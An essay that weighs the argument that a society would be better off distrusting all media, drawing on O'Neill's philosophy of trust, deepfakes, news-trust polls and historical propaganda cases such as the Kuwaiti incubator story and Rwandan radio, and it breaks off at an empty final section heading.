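# Would a society that distrusts all media be better off? Low-trust information environments and the case against epistemic nihilism

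## Basic concepts of trust in reports and recordings

Most of what people know about public events comes from testimony, meaning what other people have said, written or published, and they can check very little of it themselves. Some writers argue that trusted media have distorted events so often that the public would be better off believing none of these outlets, and that convincing AI fakes may do good by ending misplaced trust. Others reply that a public without shared sources cannot know anything in common. The two sides disagree about facts, but they also use "trust" to mean several different things.

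In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump at first suggested that the missile might have been another country's, since the United States sells Tomahawks abroad. Iran then released a video as evidence that the missile was American, as CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) recounts. Suppose three people who were not there watch such a video. One believes it because she can see the missile in it. Another ignores it because anyone can fake a video. The third asks who published it, what the publisher stands to gain, and whether anyone without a stake in the war has examined the same strike.

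The weight a person gives a report is how far it moves their beliefs. Credulity is believing whatever one is shown. Blanket distrust is giving no weight to any media report, whatever its source. Someone who scrolls past a report is practising blanket distrust if they treat all other reports the same way. Calibrated trust is giving each source the weight that its actual reliability warrants, and a viewer who asks questions about a report is trying to do this.

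Blanket distrust differs from disbelief, though the two are easy to confuse. A viewer who thought it 60% likely that the missile was American, and who gives Iran's video no weight, still thinks it 60% likely after watching. To conclude from the video that the missile was *not* American, he would have to think that Iran's government tends to publish falsehoods on such matters, and then he would be learning something from the video.

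Calibration means giving a source as much weight as its reliability warrants, and asking questions doesn't guarantee that either. Iran's government has an obvious interest in blaming the United States, so its word deserves less weight, but it can still publish a genuine recording. A viewer who dismissed the video only because of who published it might be giving it too little weight. She might also check it against a less reliable source.

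### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a source, while trustworthiness is a property of the source itself. Either can change without the other. For example, a newspaper can become more careful even as its readers come to trust it less, and people can trust a swindler.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, drawn from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, points out that nobody can have a guarantee that others will keep faith. Auditors check accounts, but someone has to trust the auditors. Where people have proof, they don't need trust. Even people who place their trust with care will therefore sometimes misplace it, so an occasional deception is no evidence that a person trusts too much. O'Neill cites the boy who cried wolf, who fooled people repeatedly before he lost his sheep. The villagers made two kinds of mistake, believing him when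 there was no wolf and ignoring him when there was one.

This is why more trust is not good in itself. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, O'Neill calls it "a stupid aim" and cites the people who put their savings with Bernard Madoff, who ran a giant fraud, as an example of too much trust. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. On this view, a campaign that raised trust in every news outlet equally would do good where the outlet was reliable and harm where it was not. Lowering trust in all of them would protect people from the unreliable outlets but make them doubt the reliable ones.

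A person or institution can also be trustworthy in some respects but not others. O'Neill might trust a schoolteacher to teach her child arithmetic but not citizenship, or a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. Similarly, a state broadcaster may be reliable on earthquakes but useless on elections, so a single reliability score leaves out much of what a viewer would want to know.

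A media outlet can be trustworthy and still give people little reason to believe it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, O'Neill says that the aim should be more trustworthiness, but concedes that judging it is not easy. *Conceptions of Press Freedom in a Globalising World* (O'Neill, 2008) argues that accuracy is not enough, because audiences also need to be able to assess what the media tell them. Without context, evidence and qualifications, they can't tell truth from rumour, even when the report is true. O'Neill suggests keeping reporting apart from commentary, correcting mistakes prominently, requiring owners and reporters to disclose their financial interests, and checking claims from unnamed sources.

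Urging people to trust does not close that gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may not be able to will themselves to trust without evidence that the other party deserves it. Its article deals mostly with trust between persons, the standard case in philosophy. A broadcaster differs from a friend because a viewer usually has no personal history with it and gets no chance to question it.

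### Distrust of a source, of a medium and of all media

Someone who says "I don't trust that video" may distrust its source, such as a particular ministry, newspaper or anonymous account. She may distrust video as a medium, whoever publishes it. Or she may distrust all media, and doubt a printed court report as much as a clip on a phone.

Distrust of a source, distrust of a medium and distrust of all media call for different evidence. A record of past falsehoods justifies distrust of a source. Distrust of a medium depends on how easily people can forge things in it, so cheap video generators are a reason to trust video less. Distrust of all media would require showing much more: that no outlet in any medium is reliable enough to heed, or that people cannot identify the reliable ones. An exposed fake video discredits the account that posted it and reminds everyone that video can be faked,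 but it is almost no evidence about whether a wire agency's written casualty figures are accurate.

Distrust of a medium can make the source matter more. A convincing recording used to count as some evidence whoever published it, so a hostile government's footage might persuade people who would never take that government's word. If viewers stop giving video that credit, they will believe the footage about as much as they believe its publisher, and they will mainly need to know who released it. People who distrust all media can't fall back on trusting the source. Epistemic nihilism, the view that no public source can give knowledge, would give a reason for such distrust, though many people distrust all media out of weariness and without any theory.

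Selective trust is not the same as calibrated trust, because people can choose sources for reasons other than reliability. In *Why we are not in a post-truth era*, Terry Flew (2026) describes a part of the political right that gives more weight to a speaker's political orientation than to adherence to the facts. People who choose sources this way can end up credulous towards one set of outlets and closed to another.

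### Discernment and scepticism bias

Calibration is hard to observe because nobody has a full record of how reliable every source is. A simpler test is to show people a mix of true and false reports and count how many of each they accept. These counts give two measures.

Discernment is the share of true reports a person accepts minus the share of false reports she accepts. Scepticism bias is the share of true reports she rejects minus the share of false reports she accepts. The four imaginary readers below each see 100 true reports and 100 false ones.

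| Reader | True, accepted | True, rejected | False, accepted | False, rejected | Discernment | Scepticism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Believes nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| Careful | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Wary | 70 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 60 | +20 |

A reader who believes nothing never falls for a fake, but he has no discernment, because he treats true and false reports alike. The same is true of a reader who believes everything.

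The careful and the wary reader are equally discerning, and each judges 160 of the 200 reports correctly. They tie because half the reports are true and half are false. With 900 true reports and 100 false ones, the careful reader would judge 800 correctly and the wary reader 720. With 100 true reports and 900 false ones, the wary reader would do better, with 880 correct to the careful reader's 800. The right amount of suspicion therefore depends on the proportion of reports in circulation that are false.

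The distinction also matters for judging remedies. Suppose a media literacy lesson turns the careful reader into the wary one. She now accepts half as many falsehoods, and an examiner who tested her only on false reports would call the lesson a success, even though she has become harder to convince without getting better at telling true from false.

### Synthetic media by late 2026

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that a generative AI model produces. A deepfake is synthetic media that passes for a recording of a real person or event. An AI-made cartoon is synthetic but not a deepfake. An old, genuine war video with a false caption is neither, though it may mislead just as many people.

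By late 2026, making a passable fake cost far less than it had in earlier decades, when a forger needed actors, a studio or a skilled editor. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both released in 2025, could turn a written description into a short video with matching speech and sound. Many viewers could not reliably tell these videos from recordings. At launch, OpenAI charged developers ten cents per second of standard Sora 2 video, so a twelve-second clip cost $1.20.

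CBS News reports that Hany Farid, a prominent deepfake specialist, estimates that half of the online material that reaches a wide audience is fake. This is one expert's estimate, not a count, and it doesn't measure how many viewers believed the fakes. Still, a viewer who accepted the estimate would have good reason to stop assuming that a clip from an unknown account shows real events.

Flew cautions against reading this as the end of an age of truth. He argues that AI and social media let people make and spread misinformation faster, but that it belongs to a long history of propaganda, political spin and conspiracy theories. He adds that trust never depended on facts alone. He is right that deception is old, but now that fakes are easy to make, a recording proves less when nobody vouches for it.

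### How much people say they trust the news

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries for its 2026 *Digital News Report*. Hungary had the lowest trust, with only 17% of Hungarians saying they trust the news overall, down five points in a year, according to the Hungarian news site Telex (2026). Trust varies widely between countries. In the institute's 2025 edition, the average was 40%, while Finland's figure was 67%.

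In the United States, 33% of adults told the polling company Gallup in September 2026 that they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. The share was between 68% and 72% in the 1970s, but it had dropped to 53% by 1997 and was 28% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*. In the 2025 poll, another 36% said they had "not very much" confidence and 34% said they had none at all. The views reported by this last group come closest to blanket distrust.

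*U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026), Gallup's report on its 2026 poll, attributes the recovery mainly to Republicans. Their trust in the media rose from 8% to 22% in a year, while Democrats' slipped from 51% to 50% and independents' stood at 31%, according to *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026). The 2025 poll had a sample of 1,000 and a margin of error of four points, as Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* reports. If the 2026 poll was similar, chance alone could produce the overall rise of five points, but the jump among Republicans is too large for that explanation. American journalism is unlikely to have become so much more reliable in a year, so something other than its trustworthiness probably changed Republicans' answers.

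The wording of the question also matters. Gallup asks whether "the mass media", such as newspapers, television and radio, report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". A person who finds her newspaper accurate but unfair has to give one answer covering both opinions. So does someone who trusts the local station but distrusts the national ones. O'Neill complained in 2002 that people answering polls on trust smooth out the distinctions they really draw and report an average. That average can hide differences between outlets. Hungary has the lowest trust in news of the 48 countries surveyed, yet Hungarians in the same survey still ranked some outlets as more reliable than others, with RTL and HVG ahead of Telex.

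These polls also don't measure discernment, because they don't test whether the outlets a person trusts are the accurate ones. A trust level of 33% could be appropriate if a country's press is bad, or too low if it is good.

O'Neill also objects that people can easily say they distrust something without acting on it. People who seriously mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, and where they have such a choice, their conduct is better evidence of trust than their answers to a pollster. Where they have no choice, their conduct shows little about trust either way. With news, people have some choice. They can easily swap one newspaper for another, so their reading habits are good evidence of whether they distrust a particular source. But hardly anyone can live without news from any medium, even second-hand through friends, so reading habits reveal very little about how many people distrust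 all media.

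## The argument that a society distrusting all media would be better off

People who can't avoid the news can still refuse to believe it, and some writers think they should. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Media that people trusted have often distorted important events.
2. People have acted on these distortions, at great cost to themselves or others.
3. Audiences cannot tell at the time which reports are false or misleading.
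4. So people would suffer less harm if they believed none of the media.

Under this argument, convincing AI-generated fakes would also do some good if they became so common that people stopped believing anything they see or read, because that distrust would make the public safer.

Few writers defend the whole argument. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, comes close in a blog post responding to the complaint that AI fakes have destroyed our "shared reality", which he doubts ever existed. When he was a working-class labourer in eastern Ontario, Harvard-educated journalists described a world that never matched his own, and he didn't trust them. He thinks news media have always misrepresented the world, even without AI, and that people can move forward once they accept that they can't trust media "at face value". His position is milder than total distrust, since a reader who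 doesn't take a report at face value can still give it some weight.

### Decaeneus's ranking of three situations

Decaeneus, a user of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, sees both a loss and a benefit in people no longer being able to trust video. One post in *Decaeneus's Shortform*, written the day after Google released the AI video generator Veo 3, calls the decades when people could simply believe video a luxury. Another, more optimistic post argues that people are now tempted to believe the story that comes with genuine but staged footage, and will stop once they know that any footage may be fake.

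In the discussion of that post, Decaeneus ranked three situations. In the best, every video is true and people know it. In the next best, anyone can fake a video without effort, and people know that too. In the worst, videos are often false or misleading but most people believe them. Decaeneus thinks the public is already more or less in the worst situation, and that AI will move it to the middle one, which would be an improvement even though the transition may be difficult.

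The argument that things are already so bad rests on how clips reach people online. People who don't choose their sources carefully mostly see what others promote for money, clicks or influence, and truth hardly matters for those purposes. Viewers have overlooked this because faking a video used to be expensive, so they assumed that what they saw was genuine, but they can't keep assuming that when faking costs nothing.

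One commenter replied that a person who assumes everything is fake can learn only what they can experience and check for themselves. Decaeneus answered that people have always been able to fake text, yet readers still trust some of it based on who wrote it and how it reached them, and that they would come to treat video the same way.

This is a good answer, but it is incompatible with the conclusion that people should believe none of the media. A viewer who judges a video by its publisher must trust some publishers. Decaeneus recommends distrusting a medium and trusting sources instead.

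Another commenter pointed out that telling viewers to judge a video by its source doesn't help much if they can't identify the source. A small number of publishers used to distribute most recordings, and they earned trust partly by labelling what was fiction. Now anyone can distribute a video, and easy fakery removes other clues to where it came from.

In a further reply, a commenter attacked the ranking itself, arguing that a world in which all video is true is impossible and therefore irrelevant, and that the other two situations are the same world, because people can easily fake video in both and the only difference is who falls for it. That is accurate, but it doesn't refute Decaeneus, since it matters a great deal how many people believe falsehoods. The commenter's more damaging point, made in passing, was that plenty of people deny that well-documented photographs from decades ago are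 genuine. The ranking counts the people who believe false videos but leaves out those who reject true ones. If the public moves from believing nearly everything to doubting nearly everything, it makes fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second, and calling the change an improvement would require comparing the two.

*GenAI and a Skeptical Hypothesis World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes much the same transition as a disaster. In its scenario, forgers exploit one channel of information after another, and people stop trusting each in turn until they feel that they can't know things at all. Decaeneus expects viewers who lose faith in video to start asking about sources, while this author expects them to give up. Neither offers evidence about which is more likely.

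### Four cases of distortion

The historical premise doesn't depend on AI. Four well-known cases support it, though not all equally well.

During the First World War, Britain and France claimed that German soldiers had bayoneted Belgian babies. The Allies later acknowledged that this was false, according to Middle East Watch's *Kuwait's Stolen Incubators* (1992), a human rights group's report on a similar, later story. But the German army had killed thousands of Belgian civilians in 1914, so a reader who rejected every atrocity report would also have been wrong. Once exposed, the false stories also contributed to scepticism a generation later about reports of the Nazi death camps, according to the same report.

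Soviet censors altered photographs to keep up with changes in the leadership. *Deepfakes, Intellectual Cynics, and the Cultivation of Digital Sensibility* (Matthews, 2022) gives the classic example of a photograph of Nikolai Yezhov, Stalin's secret police chief, walking beside Stalin along the Moscow Canal. After Yezhov fell from power and a Soviet court had him shot, retouchers removed him from the picture. Anyone who trusted the new version would have thought he had never been there, though many Soviet adults must have remembered him, since the newspapers had praised him a few years earlier. The British collector David King exposed this and many similar forgeries by finding the original prints and publishing them next to the altered ones. Yezhov had overseen hundreds of thousands of executions, but the retouching didn't cause them. The case is good evidence that official media lied, but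 weak evidence that believing this lie did much harm.

The incubator story of 1990 is better evidence of the harm that trust can do. In October, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl known only as Nayirah told the Human Rights Caucus of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them on the cold floor to die. Hill & Knowlton, a large public relations firm, had organised the Kuwaiti side of the hearing for a lobby group that got about 95% of its money from the Kuwaiti government. The firm had tested various horror stories on focus groups and apparently concluded that this one would move Americans most, according to MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992). Hill & Knowlton denied any wrongdoing.

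Other witnesses followed. A man who presented himself to the United Nations Security Council as a surgeon said that 120 newborn babies had been buried under his supervision, and that he had buried 40 from incubators himself. He was an orthodontist, and he later admitted that he didn't know where the babies had come from. The council authorised war two days after that session. Amnesty International published a figure of 312 deaths. President Bush referred to the story at least six times in the month before the bombing began, according to the London Review of Books' *Human Rights and Wrongs*. Phoenix New Times' *MIA* reports the journalist John MacArthur's finding that six pro-war senators cited it in their speeches. The Senate approved the war by 52 votes to 47, so the story could have decided the outcome by changing a few votes. The speeches can't show whether it changed any, because the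 senators may have cited it to support a decision they had already made.

Journalists and human rights investigators helped to discredit the story. Middle East Watch had been interviewing doctors who had escaped from Kuwait, and in December 1990 it said publicly that it couldn't confirm the claim. Just after the bombing started, Alexander Cockburn asked in a Los Angeles Times column (1991) how a Kuwaiti hospital could have had so many incubators when one of the largest hospitals in Los Angeles had 13. After the war, John Martin of ABC News interviewed senior Kuwaiti doctors, and Middle East Watch visited the hospitals and read the cemetery records. The records showed that one cemetery had buried 30 infants on 24 August 1990, more than it usually buried in a month. Nineteen of them had died before the invasion. The bodies had stayed in the morgue because families had fled without claiming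 them and the hospitals were short of staff. Nothing in the records suggested that soldiers had pulled any of the infants from incubators. Amnesty withdrew its support for the story, and by early 1992 the public knew that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States.

Iraqi forces had killed hundreds of people in Kuwait and detained more than ten thousand. Middle East Watch complained that the invented atrocity had drawn attention away from the real ones.

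Twelve years later, many American news outlets repeated official claims that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. In September 2002, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which American officials believed were meant for enriching uranium. Members of the government cited the report on television the same day. The United States invaded in March 2003, and the war and the fighting that followed killed more than a hundred thousand Iraqi civilians. Before the invasion, United Nations inspectors had said that the tubes suited ordinary rockets, and reporters at the Knight Ridder newspaper chain had written about doubts inside the intelligence agencies. In 2004, an American-led survey group reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The *Times* acknowledged that year that some of its coverage had not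 been as rigorous as it should have been.

These cases show that trusted media can get very important things wrong, but not how often this happens. They are famous because they were scandals, and four scandals in ninety years are little evidence of how reliable an ordinary news report is.

In each of these cases, the false claim came from a government, or people working for one, with an obvious interest in a war or in its own reputation. Nayirah was an anonymous witness whose account outsiders could not check. A reader who gave little weight to unconfirmed claims from interested parties would have avoided much of the error without giving up on the press.

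Doubting whether the video was real would not have protected viewers, though, because Nayirah really did say those words on camera. Decaeneus hopes that a habit of suspecting fakes would carry over to genuine recordings of people lying. It might, but a viewer who has learned to look for signs of AI could just as easily become less suspicious after finding none.

### What belief in propaganda did in Rwanda and Germany

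Historical cases like these can't show how much people's belief contributed to what happened next. Economists have tried to measure this for radio in two countries by comparing places that could receive a station with places that couldn't.

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, studied 1,065 villages. Rwanda is so hilly that a ridge may block the signal to one village while a neighbouring village receives it, and the locations of the ridges are unrelated to politics. He calculated each village's coverage from the transmitters' positions and a detailed terrain map, then compared villages within the same commune, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation in the genocide by the number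 of people whom local courts later prosecuted for genocidal violence, about 509,000 in all.

Villages with full coverage had 62–69% more prosecutions than similar villages with none. Few villages had full coverage, so the effect on the country as a whole was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to the station. He estimates that it added 6,000 militia members in villages that received the signal and another 16,000 through the influence of nearby villages, probably because listeners recruited their neighbours. Reception of the government's Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, had no detectable effect, so the effect came from what RTLM broadcast rather than from radio itself.

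Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, doubts the estimate because reception doesn't measure listening. Rwandans could carry radios to fields on the hillsides, where reception was better, or listen at a neighbour's house. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, but the map showed reception for only about 20% of the population.

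Some of these problems would make the estimate too low. If people in villages with no signal heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing them with people in covered villages understates the station's effect. But Danning also tested whether knowing a village's reception helps to predict its violence. He fitted the model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict the rest, repeating this with many random divisions. Given two villages, the model picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time when it included reception and 64.5% of the time when it didn't. He doesn't conclude that RTLM had no effect, and other evidence suggests that militias used it to find particular victims. But interviews with 210 perpetrators found that local people had mobilised most of them. The 10% figure is best read as a rough estimate that could be much too high or much too low.

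The effect, whatever its exact size, supports the argument for distrust less well than it seems to. Rwandans found RTLM credible but were suspicious of Radio Rwanda, so they were already choosing between sources, with disastrous results. RTLM also told Hutus, truthfully, that the authorities wouldn't punish them for killing Tutsis and would treat those who refused as accomplices of the enemy. Someone who disbelieved every lie about the Tutsis could still have acted on that information, so disbelieving the lies would have prevented only part of the harm.

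The German evidence supports both sides of the argument. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) relies on a reversal in the political slant of German radio. Until 1929, radio carried almost no politics. The democratic Weimar government then began to broadcast political news in its own favour and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, took over the stations, and spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

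The economists compared voting across 958 districts with stronger and weaker radio signals, and checked their results against the number of radio subscriptions. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, after the Nazis had taken control of the stations, they would have won 41.0% without radio instead of 43.9%.

If Germans had ignored the radio, the Nazis would have won about four points more in 1930 and about three fewer in 1933. The government's programming was hardly neutral, and estimated vote shares don't measure whether the broadcasts were true. Still, while advocates of blanket distrust point only to what people lost by believing the radio in 1933, this study shows that believing it earlier had protected them from the same party.

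Adena and colleagues also found that listeners could resist propaganda. Later in the 1930s, Nazi broadcasts increased the number of antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and deportations of Jews, many of which followed denunciations by neighbours. Where antisemitism had historically been low despite a sizeable Jewish community, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. One measure of historical antisemitism was whether the town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death. These listeners probably rejected the propaganda because it clashed with what they already believed. That protected them, but the same habit would lead people with worse convictions to reject the truth.

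### Accustoming people to fakes on purpose

A more modest proposal would use harmless fakes to prepare people for dangerous ones. In *Desensitizing Deepfakes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Phib worries about a convincing fake video in which an American president announces a nuclear attack on Russia. People who had already seen many absurd fakes of presidents might stop to question it. The proposal is modeled on a popular series of clips in which AI-generated voices of American presidents bicker over the video game *Minecraft*.

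In the comments, Phib adds that the worst fake might be one that leads to an immediate decision. Voters have months to examine an election fake, but a government that thinks it is under attack may have only minutes. This is the best reason for wanting people to be skeptical in advance. It also casts doubt on the method, because the people who would launch missiles can check a report against warning systems or by telephone, and having seen funny videos should make little difference to their decision.

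Phib was unsure about the proposal and noted in the post that showing what deepfakes can do might give ideas to people who want to misuse them. A commenter objected that many adults may not know what a deepfake is and, if flooded with fakes, might conclude that the world is even crazier than it is. The commenter would prefer open teaching. More fakes would also mean more false beliefs for people like an older viewer the post mentions. After watching a fake video of President Biden saying appalling things, this viewer thought it more likely that he had said them than that the video was fake.

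The proposal is meant to make people consider that a shocking video might be fake. Even if it worked, it wouldn't amount to blanket distrust, because a person who considers this and then checks a news agency has become more careful but still trusts the agency.

### Cavedon-Taylor on why deepfakes have not swung elections

Dan Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, suggests that distrust may already be protecting people. Sexual deepfakes have seriously harmed women, but he finds no evidence that deepfakes have had much influence on an election. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican nomination used fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a medical adviser whom many Republicans disliked. DeSantis dropped out half a year later, and Trump later won the presidency. An analysis of similar attempts in ten other countries that year also found little effect.

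Participants in *Where Are All the Deepfakes?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, were puzzled by the same thing, and one wondered whether the technology was good enough yet. Cavedon-Taylor rejects that explanation. As early as 2019, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice so well that an employee who knew him transferred $243,000 to them. A political fake doesn't have to be perfect, because people glance at it on a small screen and pass it on.

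His own explanation is that politics is already hostile to truth. Voters hear so much spin, boasting and lying that they doubt most political information and dismiss suspicious clips, so forgers have little reason to make them. If reformers made politicians honest, voters would probably become more trusting, and a convincing fake could then do real damage. He calls this a catch-22, because the lies continue without reform but ending them would make fakes more dangerous.

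Cavedon-Taylor calls this the "nihilistic" view, but it differs from epistemic nihilism because he doesn't deny that public sources can give knowledge. He claims only that deepfakes are one reason against reform, which other reasons may outweigh. He doesn't praise low trust. He thinks dishonest politics is bad for democracy and that its protection against deepfakes is an ironic side effect. He presents his view as a possibility to prepare for, without predicting it.

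He also argues against people who expect fakes to do less harm as they become more common. The philosophers Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga compare deepfakes to harmless snakes with the stripes of venomous ones. The disguise works only while the mimics are fairly rare. If there were too many, predators would stop taking the stripes seriously, and viewers would likewise start to ignore recordings if there were too many deepfakes. Marco Viola and Cristina Voto similarly suggest that if most intimate images were known to be fakes, people would no longer assume that such an image revealed anything about the person in it.

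Cavedon-Taylor answers that recordings are most people's only access to their leaders. Voters use recordings to check what a politician promised, so they would lose a great deal by ignoring them. He adds that a fake can do harm even when nobody believes it, because a disgusting image of a candidate may stay in a voter's mind. He also notes that an optimist in 1994 might have predicted that people would learn to ignore internet trolls, who went on to publish their victims' addresses and send armed police to their homes.

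His objection to the optimists is stronger than his own explanation, which conflates two reasons deepfakes might be harmless. Voters may doubt the clip, or they may believe it and vote as they would have anyway. He cites evidence that people often change their beliefs without changing their votes. In those cases, distrust doesn't protect the election, and a genuine recording of a crime would have no more influence than a fake.

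The catch-22 also depends on trust spreading from politicians to political information in general. Cavedon-Taylor calls this plausible but gives no direct evidence for it. Voters might learn to trust what an honest minister says and still see no reason to believe an anonymous clip of her. If so, reform would make deepfakes less dangerous, since voters would be more likely to believe her denial. He replies that no politician is credible enough to be believed by everyone against an apparent recording, and that people would be right to investigate it anyway. He is right about that, but his argument depends on the public being credulous, and voters who wait for the investigation are not.

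### From some media to all

Much of the argument for distrusting all media is correct. Trusted media have distorted important events, and people have sometimes acted on the distortions, with terrible results. Most people couldn't tell at the time. Nobody needed secret information to ask Cockburn's question about the incubators, but few readers would have thought to ask it, and few Americans read Knight Ridder's doubts about Iraq before the war. But the argument doesn't show that people should go from distrusting some media to distrusting all of them.

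That step is sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows that some wild mushrooms are poisonous, but can't tell which, should eat none of them, because she can eat something else and loses little by leaving the good ones. Someone who rejects all news may lose a lot, depending on how many reports are true and how much harm comes from missing them. None of the cases above shows that the loss would be small, and the disbelief that met reports of the death camps suggests that it can be enormous.

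People who disbelieve all media have no obvious replacement for it. They still have to act on something, usually rumour or what they already think. Many Rwandans who didn't hear RTLM heard its messages from their neighbours. What people already think may also have come from the media they now reject. An American who believed in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and then stopped believing any news, would have had no reason to change her mind when the inspectors found none.

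The argument also leaves out the people who found the distortions. They used cemetery books, original prints and inspections, and the public learned of their work from newspapers, television and published reports. Someone who gives these sources no weight loses the evidence for the first premise, so the argument may undermine itself.

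## What epistemic nihilism claims and whether it can be held

Writers use "epistemic nihilism" and similar phrases to mean a philosophical thesis about reasons, a claim about public sources, or a habit of giving up. It matters which one a critic means, because an objection that refutes the thesis may not change the habit.

### The thesis, the claim and the attitude

Epistemic nihilism, as a philosophical thesis, is the view that nobody ever has a reason to believe anything. The moral philosopher Terence Cuneo discusses it in *The Normative Web*, which defends the existence of moral facts. He argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either, such as the fact that one belief is justified and another irrational. Since some beliefs clearly are irrational, he concludes that both kinds of fact exist. An opponent can avoid this conclusion by denying that any belief is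 ever justified or irrational, but Cuneo told the philosophy site 3:16 AM that doing so has consequences that are very hard to accept. One of them, according to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is that the thesis defeats itself, because if it is true, there is no reason to believe it.

That doesn't prove the thesis false. The philosopher Bart Streumer points out that the argument shows only what would follow if the thesis were true. *Non-Normative Epistemology?* (2014), a blog post that calls epistemic nihilism an "intellectual black hole", offers another defence. A modest nihilist could recommend logic and simplicity as rules of a game that others may join, without claiming that anyone ought to play. But the thesis has little to do with media, because it counts against a reader's own eyesight as much as against her newspaper and gives her no reason to prefer one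 to the other.

The claim that no public source can give anyone knowledge is narrower. Someone who accepts it can still trust her own eyes and memory, and perhaps people she knows. Many people hold opinions that lean this way. Half of the American teenagers in a survey described by Columbia Journalism Review believe that journalists make up quotes and other details, and 60% think they take photos and videos out of context. These beliefs fall short of the full claim, since a teenager could hold both and still trust the weather forecast.

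Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who warned about false news before the 2016 American election, called this attitude "reality apathy". The phrase appears in a 2018 profile of him, which TRANSCEND Media Service reposted as *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis*. *The Information Apocalypse*, a blog post about his forecasts, explains that people who constantly face misinformation may start to assume that everything they see is untrustworthy and stop trying to find out what is true. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comfortably Numb* uses the phrase more broadly, for a feeling that making any difference to the world is too hard.

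Some experts fear this attitude more than any particular deception. A policy adviser surveyed for *The Verification Crisis* (2026) worried that people would "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether". The survey did not measure whether the public is moving toward this view. Ovadya (2018), in *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, asks whether it would be worse for everyone to believe lies or for no one to believe anything. He doesn't choose, but says people need to trust the trustworthy and disregard the rest.

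An attitude can't be true or false, but people can have better or worse reasons for it. Someone may give up looking for the truth because she thinks no public source can tell her anything, in which case her apathy is only as reasonable as that claim. Or she may think she could find the truth but that it would take too much time. Showing her that reliable sources exist would address the first reason but not the second.

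### Whether generative AI makes the claim true

Philosophers have long imagined situations in which all of a person's experience misleads her. René Descartes supposed that a demon was deceiving him about everything. In a modern version, the person is a brain in a vat that someone feeds false sensations. A common answer is fallibilism, the view that people can know things without ruling out every way they might be wrong. They can ignore the demon because they have no reason to think there is one.

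The Effective Altruism Forum post that predicted people would lose trust in one channel after another argues that generative AI weakens this answer, because the sceptic's explanation, that a clip is fabricated, is no longer far-fetched. We have no evidence that Descartes's demon exists, but deepfakes do exist, and many clips are fake.

Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* makes a similar argument about luck. In the standard example, a driver passes through a county full of barn fronts with nothing behind them and happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes it is a barn, but he would have believed the same about any of the fronts, so many philosophers deny that he knows it. Someone who believes a genuine video in a feed full of deepfakes is in a similar position.

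This is right about a viewer who judges videos only by how they look. But a viewer can also check a video against other evidence, just as the driver can get out of his car and walk round the barn. Descartes's demon would fake the back of the barn too, but someone who makes a deepfake usually controls only the clip.

In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris compares viewers to a man in a thought experiment by the philosopher Barry Stroud, who wakes up locked in a room full of televisions and has no way to find out whether the screens show real events. Even if the screens all agree, he has little reason to trust them. Harris concedes that viewers can't check most footage of distant events either, and that AI could produce many consistent videos of something that never happened. But unlike the man, viewers are not locked in. Descartes answered his own doubts by arguing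 that a perfect God would not allow systematic deception. Harris relies instead on trusted sources, such as a reputable news organisation that vouches for a video.

*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) adds that people who say deepfakes threaten reality are confusing reality with pictures of it. People knew about public events before digital cameras went on sale in 1990.

Harris's answer can't refute the nihilist, because it assumes that some sources are reliable, which the nihilist denies. It does show that convincing fakes give nihilism little new support, since a careful news agency remains careful even when a forger can imitate any footage. The forum post doesn't draw the nihilist's conclusion either. It proposes that people and organisations cryptographically sign what they publish, so that readers can tell who released it. Signing would be pointless if no source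 deserved belief.

### How much people would have to stop believing

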